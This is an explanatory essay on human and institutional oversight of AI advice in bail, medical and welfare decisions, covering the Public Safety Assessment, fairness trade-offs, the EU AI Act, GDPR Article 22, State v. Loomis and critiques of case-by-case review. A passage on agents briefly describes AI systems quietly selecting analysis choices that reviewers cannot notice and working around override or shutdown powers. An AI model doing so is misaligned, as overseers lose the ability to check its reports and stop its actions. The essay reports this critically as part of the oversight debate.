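# Human Oversight of AI Advice in Important Decisions

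## AI advice, human oversight and the two questions in dispute

AI systems now advise people who make important decisions about others, such as whether a defendant is released before trial, whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, who gets a job interview, and who keeps a welfare benefit. A person usually keeps the formal right to decide. An *AI adviser* is a system whose output informs a decision that a person or institution formally makes. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the advice and may accept or overrule it, and an *override* is a decision that departs from it. *Human oversight* means any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop an AI system before, during or after a decision. People disagree about how much and what kind of oversight AI advice needs. They also disagree about whether a flawed model corrects the errors of human reasoning or entrenches them.

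### From court records to a bail decision

Bail is among the most closely studied of these decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees each arrested person at a first hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires a payment to the court for release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial there. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that several American states and many counties use.

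The PSA was developed from old court records. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool's users, researchers searched approximately 750,000 cases for the facts that best predicted three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Error can enter at this stage because arrests stand in for crimes. An arrest is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity used in training in place of the thing one wants to predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that many crimes never reach the records and that the size of the gap depends partly on how much a place spends on policing. They have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates. The records also suffer from *selective labels*, because they show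 what released defendants did, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The resulting model is short enough to work out by hand. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge, criminal history and past court attendance, but not race or gender. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for each. For example, a 21-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction, one missed court date last year and another charge pending would get seven of 13 possible points on the scale for new criminal activity: two for age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. The same person would get four of seven points on the scale for missed court dates. A fixed table then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6, and a separate sum determines whether the printout carries a warning flag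 for violence.

Suppose a court dismissed the pending charge and nobody updated the file. That mistake accounts for three of the seven points. A person can catch it, since the printout lists the nine inputs and the events behind them, and a defence lawyer may know about the dismissal.

A risk score becomes advice only when it is matched to conditions of release. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police draws up a grid to do this, a step that openly involves value judgments. A person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low, so many teams add separate guidance for serious charges. In the 29 Indiana counties that *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* examined, the grids gave the charge more weight than the risk assessment. Dane County's formula could recommend cash bail,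 whereas APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits counties from putting financial conditions in the grid. Two counties can therefore compute the same score for the same person but give their judges different advice.

The judge then decides, and the other information available to the judge varies a great deal. Many judges hear argument from both sides and learn about the defendant's family, work and housing. In the four Utah counties that *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers, there was no hearing. The judge worked from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal history search the judge chose to run and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting a judge overrule a formula: errors in the data and unusual facts that make the formula unreliable for the case.

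Judges do use that freedom. The Dane County judge departed from the recommendation in about 24 per cent of the cases where it was provided. Where it was withheld, the judge's decision differed from what the formula would have recommended in about 30 per cent of cases. In most of these disagreements, the formula was harsher than the judge. In Utah, the judges were harsher than the formula. In 46 per cent of all cases decided with the PSA, the recommendation was release and the judge set cash bail. The figure was 53 per cent for cases decided without the PSA, based on what the formula would have recommended.

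The last issue is the outcome. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. However accurate it is, it does not estimate what cash bail would change. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would not be arrested again with or without cash bail, those whom cash bail would keep from a new arrest, those for whom it would lead to one, and those who would be arrested regardless. A judge cannot tell from a high score whether cash bail would prevent a new arrest or make no difference, and cannot rule out from a low score that cash bail would lead to one.

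In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, a model predicts the outcome *Y* from recorded facts *X*, so its prediction is *f*(*X*). The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that the model lacks, such as an expression of remorse, and *ε* for irrelevant influences, such as fatigue. The decision *D* depends on both predictions and on aims unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence. Much of the argument over AI advice concerns the relative size of *U* and *ε*, or how much relevant information people have that the model lacks compared with how much irrelevant influences affect them.

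### Four kinds of adviser

The PSA is simple arithmetic, and most risk scores in criminal justice use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Research on AI advice still includes them because their reviewers also have to decide how far to trust a number they didn't produce. Reviewers can't check a risk score when they make the decision, because the outcome it predicts is still in the future.

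The reviewer of an *image classifier* has more evidence for judging its output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines CT scans of the head, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist can look at the same scan. But the clinician's role still shifts from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality.

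A *language model* gives advice in prose, usually with reasons. The advice may be a drafted message to a patient, or a memorandum that sets out the case for detention and answers the judge's objections one by one. The reviewer has to weigh an argument rather than inspect a table of points, and the argument can be well written but rest on a false premise.

*Agents* are AI systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own, so they can also do the analysis behind the advice. Suppose a county asks an agent whether cash bail improves court attendance. Before it recommends anything, the agent must choose which years to include, which defendants to leave out, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to select among such choices and hard for anyone to notice the selection. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning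 in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents reached different conclusions from identical data, and that their decisions may depend on prior beliefs that appear neither in the task nor in the record of the decision. A reviewer who reads only the final recommendation is unlikely to notice these problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users must also pursue a goal with the system while granting it permissions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its steps.

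### Who oversees, and when

Oversight can come at four points, and different people hold it at each.

| When | Who usually holds it | In the bail example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Regulators, purchasing agencies, local policy teams | The county tests the score on past cases and agrees on the grid |
| Review of each case | The judge, doctor or caseworker, sometimes with a second reviewer | The judge reads the printout and sets or waives bail |
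| Monitoring across cases | Developers, auditors, universities, public agencies | Analysts compare scores with later arrests and count overrides |
| Appeal afterwards | The person affected, and a court or tribunal | The defence asks a later hearing to change the bail condition |

Public debate is mostly about reviewing individual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, focuses on this kind of review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But some errors can't be seen in any single case. If a system's scores run too high for one neighbourhood, each result looks plausible and the error shows only in the totals. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time, where someone corrects single outputs; systemic, where developers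 track the system over many cases and retrain or redesign it; and compliance, where an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

Bail decisions are already monitored across cases. APPR asks counties to revalidate the PSA every few years. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, from the University of New Mexico, is one such check by an outside body. In Washington, the Pretrial Services Agency, which is unrelated to the PSA score, measures how often judges agree with its recommendations. *Institutional oversight* is oversight by an organisation or public body through approval, testing, audit and appeal, rather than by a reviewer working case by case.

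The phrase "human in the loop" also covers two different roles. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A gate is someone without whom the process can't produce a result, such as an official who must approve an action before the system takes it. A switch is someone who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself, such as an official who has an hour to object before the system acts. The bail judge is a gate, because there is no bail decision without the judge, but that position alone does not make the judge an effective check on the score. A person whose signature is required is also a gate, however little thought they give it. For Baum and Laux, the oversight that the law demands also requires that the person be prepared and able to intervene, and they consider it a design problem when one person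 has to be both decision-maker and overseer.

### Bias, noise and related terms

*Ground truth* is the outcome or standard that one can use to score a decision as right or wrong. A biopsy can provide it for a suspected tumour, but nothing comparable exists for the proper amount of damages in a libel case. Where ground truth exists, errors take two forms. *Bias* is consistent error in one direction, as when a judge regularly overrates the danger from low-risk people whose current charge sounds serious. *Noise* is inconsistency between judgments of similar cases, in no particular direction, as when two judges in the same courthouse treat the same file differently or one judge is stricter on some mornings than on others.

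*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. For example, a radiologist sees no flag on a scan and moves on without searching it. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgment. A judge who would have set bail at $500 sets it at $2,000 after hearing a request for $10,000. This can happen even if the number comes from a person rather than a machine, and even if the judge doesn't trust it. Some procedures guard against both effects with *cognitive forcing*, which makes the reviewer commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

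*Entrenchment* occurs when using a model makes an existing error more frequent, more uniform or harder to remove. The PSA's scoring shows how this could happen. A past sentence to incarceration adds two points to a defendant's score for new criminal activity. If a county's courts jail one group more readily than another for the same offence, the extra sentences raise that group's later scores, and every judge in the county then sees the higher scores.

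The word "bias" also has a narrower use, for unfairness to a group of people, and a model can be biased in one sense but not the other. A model that overstates everyone's risk by ten percentage points is biased in the statistical sense but favours no group. If a model instead overstates risk by ten points for one half of the population and understates it by ten for the other half, its average error is zero, but it is unfair to half the population.

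Even a score with no such error can look unfair by one measure and fair by another. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) alleged that software used across the United States to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. The controversy led researchers to define fairness formally, and the definitions turned out to conflict. Suppose "high risk" means a 60 per cent chance of rearrest and "low risk" a 20 per cent chance, in both of two groups of 100 people. The model rates 50 people high risk in group A and 20 in group B. Of the 60 people in group A who are never rearrested, 20 were labelled high risk, or one in three. In group B, it is 8 out of 72, or one in nine. The label means the same thing in both groups, but people who are never rearrested are three times as likely to receive it in group A. No imperfect model can satisfy both standards except in unusual circumstances,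 such as equal rates of rearrest in both groups, so someone has to choose between them.

### Two questions, and why they are separate

The first question is whether AI advice should be subject to human oversight and to ethical principles such as non-discrimination and accountability, and if so, who should oversee it and at what point. The second is whether advice from a biased or otherwise flawed model corrects errors in people's reasoning or entrenches them.

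Whether an AI model improves decisions or entrenches error is a separate question from whether a person should oversee it. A model that reduces error on average can still fail badly in rare cases, and a defendant may be owed a decision from someone who can answer for it, however accurate the model is on average. If a model does entrench error, adding a reviewer may not help, because the reviewer may share the error or defer to the model. It could be better to audit the model or withdraw it.

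The quality of a model does not determine its effect on decisions either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a risk score may predict well without predicting better than judges do, and that it may outperform judges on its own without improving their decisions when they use it as advice. This is why researchers compare three decision systems: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. A similar problem arises with fairness. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, which concluded that removing bias from the scores would not necessarily remove it from how they are used, since judges there weighed age, gender and race alongside the assessment.

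The debate has two opposing positions on oversight and two on the effects of AI advice. On oversight, some hold that a human reviewer with real power to overrule the model should stand behind every important decision. Others hold that reviewers are too unreliable for this, and that institutions should provide the safeguards through testing, audit and appeal. On effects, some hold that even an imperfect model corrects human judgment, because people are more biased and less consistent than the model. Their opponents hold that a flawed model learns human errors from its training data and spreads them with more authority and uniformity than any single biased official could. Either position on oversight is compatible with either position on effects. For example, someone can believe that models mostly correct human judgment and still want a judge to be able to overrule them.

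## The case for a human reviewer who can overrule the model

People who want a human reviewer behind every important decision give four reasons: reviewers catch the model's errors, they know facts that the model lacks, someone has to answer for the decision, and the person affected has a claim to judgment by another person and to a way of contesting the result. Speeches and statutes often combine these reasons, but each can be right or wrong independently of the others. Only the first two depend on reviewers judging well, although the other two have requirements of their own.

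### Catching errors and supplying missing facts

Testing can't remove every fault from a model, and the reviewer is the last person who can stop a faulty recommendation before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *Article 14* directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A reviewer can be useful without outperforming the model, because two imperfect checks can catch more errors than one if they fail on different cases.

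The reviewer does have to tell bad advice from good. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who overrules half of the 20 wrong answers corrects ten decisions. But if the reviewer also overrules one in eight of the 80 right answers, ten correct decisions become wrong, and the number of errors stays the same. More generally, let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *c* the rate at which the reviewer overrules wrong advice and *w* the rate at which the reviewer overrules right advice. Review reduces errors only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*. With a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. At 95 per cent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. So the better the model, the more discerning the reviewer must be, at least when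 all errors are equally serious. When overruling right advice does less harm than accepting wrong advice, a lower ratio is enough. For example, a radiologist who orders one needless second scan for every bleed caught that the model missed has done well.

A reviewer who is worse than the model on ordinary files can still improve the results by overruling it only when they know a relevant fact that it lacks. A bail score adds points for a missed court date, but the defendant may have been in hospital that day. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly favoured formulas over experts, gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

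This argument still depends on the reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer can mistake an irrelevant detail for a broken leg. The reviewer also needs information the model lacks. A judge who hears both sides in a courtroom may learn about the hospital stay, but the Utah judges who set bail without a hearing had little beyond the file, so the argument is much weaker in their case.

### Answering for the decision and hearing the person affected

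Nobody can dismiss a model, vote it out or cross-examine it. If an agency can say that "the system" refused a benefit, the claimant has no one to hold to account. Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument to AI scientists in October 2026, warning that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure people's responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He wants human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and a bail decision is about freedom.

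Responsibility requires control over the decision. It doesn't require accuracy, because an official who decides badly is still answerable, and answerability matters most when the decision is bad. A caseworker who has ninety seconds per file, can't see the inputs and works for a manager who discourages overrides has little control. Their signature gives the public someone to blame, but the blame falls on the person least able to prevent the error. Anyone who seriously defends human review on grounds of responsibility therefore has to ask for time, training and real authority for the reviewer, as well as a signature.

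The last argument concerns the person affected by the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that people who can't see why an algorithm decided against them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken result. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives a similar reason for having AI rules, using hiring and public benefits as examples. An older idea is that a court should judge defendants as individuals and not as members of a statistical group, so a defendant should be able to speak to someone who could be persuaded by a good argument.

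This claim holds even if reviewers are no more accurate than the model. Courts don't withdraw the right to a hearing when a study finds that judges predict poorly. Judges generalise too, often from less data, but a defendant can persuade a judge that a generalisation doesn't fit their case, whereas a points table has no way to take that argument into account.

Neither argument, however, shows that a person must review every case. A minister can answer for a benefits system without reading a single file, and an appeal body can hear only those who complain. The case for reviewing decisions before they take effect has to rest on the harm that appeals come too late to prevent or never address. A defendant who spends a weekend in jail may lose a job before any appeal, and many people never appeal because they don't know that a model was involved.

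### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, classifies tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts as high-risk, with no exemption, because they profile people. In one example, a tool that scores detained young people's risk of reoffending counts as high-risk even though officials make the final decision and consider other information. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a tool as simple as the PSA, because the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and a clerk can add up the PSA's points on paper.

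According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 61*, AI may support a judge's decision-making power but not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts judgments as high-risk. A system that reads the judge's own finished draft and points out factual questions the draft leaves open can avoid the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. The order matters because, in the second case, the judge has formed a view before the system contributes.

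Article 14 mainly addresses the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the user to adopt. These measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

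A human reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For a bail score, that would include knowing that it predicts arrests rather than crimes, how often it is wrong, and what to look for if its input records go out of date.

Reviewers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular danger in systems that advise human decision-makers. This requirement is modest, because no one has to measure the bias or show that reviewers have overcome it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight laws in general rely on abilities that people mostly lack.

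A reviewer must be able to interpret the model's output correctly. A judge who misreads a Public Safety Assessment score of 4 out of 6 as a 67 per cent chance of a new arrest could detain someone whose actual risk is far lower.

Reviewers must be able to decline to use the system, or to override or reverse its output, "in any particular situation". A formal power to override can still be burdensome to use. If a court demanded written reasons for every override and none for agreement, busy judges would have a motive to agree.

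Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. This matters much more for an agent halfway through a series of actions than for a score that a court computes once and prints.

The article's strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

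The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a county court or hospital. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Requiring authority and support answers the objection about the powerless caseworker, at least in principle, though the article sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

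Much of Article 26 concerns the system over time and not the single decision. Deployers must:

- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them;
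- tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's catalogue of sensitive uses, makes or assists a decision about them.

Before first use, public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. In that assessment, they must describe how they will carry out human oversight, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

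The person affected by a decision can also ask the deployer for an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to someone who considers that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A defendant could learn that a score contributed to the bail amount, for example. The article gives no right to have the decision changed, so the defendant would still need to appeal.

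### The postponement to December 2027

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which covers much diagnostic software, the date is now 2 August 2028.

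Systems already in use have longer to comply. A court or benefits agency that installs a high-risk tool before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030. A private company's tool can stay exempt until someone significantly changes its design, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of it. A recruiter could therefore buy a CV-sorting tool in 2029 that is exempt from Articles 14 and 26, provided that the vendor first sold that tool before December 2027.

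The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and slow national authorities. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complained that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. She is right about the wording on human oversight, since Articles 14 and 26 are unchanged.

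The amended Article 4 did weaken one related duty. Organisations must still support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Article 26 will still require individual overseers to be competent. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. They advise hospitals to start training now, because clinicians can't overrule a system whose limits they don't understand.

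### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

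An organisation could get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities therefore disregard token human involvement in their 2018 guidelines. They look for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A harder case arises when one organisation computes the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit agency. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that it was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain an automated decision to OQ, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

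The court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains. According to datenrecht.ch's *EuGH C-634/21 Kreditscore der SCHUFA als automatisierte Entscheidung*, the court relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. So even when a loan officer acts last, whether a human made the decision depends on how heavily the officer relies on the score.

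That is hard to establish from a rate of agreement. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the PSA's recommendation, but did so almost as often without seeing it. A credit officer who refuses almost every applicant with a poor score might likewise have refused most of them anyway. (European criminal courts come under a separate directive with a comparable rule, so a bail score is only an illustration here.)

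The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate package on data law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft compromise among the member states that appeared to drop those changes.

Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The UK allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In most cases,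 the test therefore determines whether these safeguards apply, not whether the decision is lawful. This fits the argument for letting people contest decisions better than the argument for catching errors, because a human has to review only the cases that someone disputes.

### State v. Loomis

American law has no general equivalent. The best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case in which Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that *Machine Bias* investigated. Loomis made the arguments from contest and from individual judgment as a constitutional claim, saying that he could not contest a formula its maker kept secret and that the scores described groups and not him.

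The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim but restricted the use of the scores. A judge may consider them but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that no study has validated the scores for Wisconsin, and that such tools may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court thought Loomis could contest his score well enough by checking the answers and records that went into it, even though he could not see how the software weighed them.

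The ruling makes the judge's independence the main safeguard, but an appeal court has trouble checking that independence. A judge who has seen a high score can write sound reasons for a long sentence without knowing whether the score made those reasons seem stronger. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it covers sentencing, not bail.

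### Ethical principles for an AI adviser

Two international documents stand behind much of this law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that they already treated human oversight as a safeguard, including against uses outside a system's intended purpose. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither is binding, and both are general enough that one has to work out what they would mean for a particular system. For a bail score, a reasonable reading would be:

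| Principle | Where it appears | What it would require of a bail score |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | UNESCO | The county shows that it needs a score, and does not use one where release is nearly certain anyway |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Both | Analysts compare errors across groups, and officials state which standard of fairness they chose |
| Transparency and explainability | Both | The defence sees the inputs, the points and the recommendation before the hearing |
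| Safety and robustness | Both | Someone tests the score on local cases, repeats the test and can withdraw the score |
| Privacy | Both | The score uses only the personal data that it needs |
| Human oversight | Both | The judge can depart from the recommendation, and knows enough to tell when to do so |
| Accountability | Both | A named judge answers for the decision, and a named agency answers for the score |

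The PSA does well on transparency and COMPAS does badly, regardless of how accurately each predicts. COMPAS's secret formula could still turn out to be more accurate. If it did, a county choosing between them would have to weigh the defendant's ability to contest the score against the number of wrong predictions, and the principles do not rank these.

They also don't specify who should do the overseeing. UNESCO's text says that people or legal entities, never an AI system, must bear ultimate responsibility, but it counts both individual and public oversight as human oversight. A county could therefore claim to follow it by having either a judge read every printout or a board audit the score each quarter.

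Microsoft has drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the model itself, which puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must allow people to shut it down, and must let a job fail if it can't finish it within the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Such a code would support the powers to override and to stop in Article 14, which are of little use if an agent works around them, but it would not help a reviewer notice that the advice is wrong.

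Pope Leo told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. In his view, the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put those principles into practice.

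## The case for overseeing institutions instead of relying on reviewers

Critics of human review object to where lawmakers have put the safeguard, though few want machines to decide alone. A reviewer at the end of the process has little influence over the model, while the officials who chose it, bought it and set the reviewer's workload rarely have to justify those choices. Green (2022) gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on a particular prediction, so the argument is against relying on case-by-case review. Green thinks institutional oversight should replace it as the main safeguard.

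### Green's argument

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk tools, such as the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

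Restrictions on solely automated decisions cover few of the cases that people worry about, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Elsewhere, an agency can evade the restrictions by adding a token reviewer, and where people have a right to human intervention after a decision, the intervention often comes too late.

Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and Green cites experiments in which people mostly could not. There is also some evidence from practice. London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. The racial disparity is good evidence of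 harm, but the extra detentions alone are weaker evidence because of the selective labels problem.

None of the documents that call for "meaningful" input defines the term, but Green finds three common elements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Most judges can already disagree with the algorithm. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

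Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it even without the COMPAS scores. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show them to judges if they may never change a sentence.

Green argues that requiring a person to check the results leads officials to adopt flawed systems they would otherwise hesitate to use, even when the checks fail. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green thinks an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if the agency expects to need many overrides or if the algorithm omits something essential to the decision.

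That advice works for a known, recurring flaw, but less well for cases like Meehl's broken leg. No designer can list every unusual fact in advance, and a model can be worth using even if someone occasionally has to overrule it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame for failures over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although in a car that part protects the driver.

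Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make mistakes, but the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

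The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a harder case. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, which suggests that a person who deserves some of the blame can also be given blame that belongs to others.

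Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a publicised accident, and when they could see that something was wrong. The second condition usually applies to reviewers of AI advice, because they had the file in front of them. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

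In a similar case that Green describes, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

In medicine, the reviewer can be at risk whichever way they decide. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document and justify the choice, and they may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right. Doctors in that position have a reason to agree with the tool that is unrelated to its accuracy.

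### What a reviewer would need

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, is nearly as sceptical as Green about how case-by-case review works in practice. In its 2025 paper, it lists a dozen assumptions it considers false or unsafe, including that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, that people and machines together do better than either alone, and that explanations improve oversight. A system can hand over an unusual case only if its designers gave it a way to recognise one. Without one, a benefits system might process an application with conflicting income records as if it were ordinary.

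EDPS also questions whether reviewers really have the authority they hold on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. When an algorithm standardised exam grades in England in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

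A 2026 commentary in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* turns such failures into a list of requirements. Its authors, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, wrote it as part of a collaboration between Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, the four conditions are:

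- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- a practical ability to intervene.

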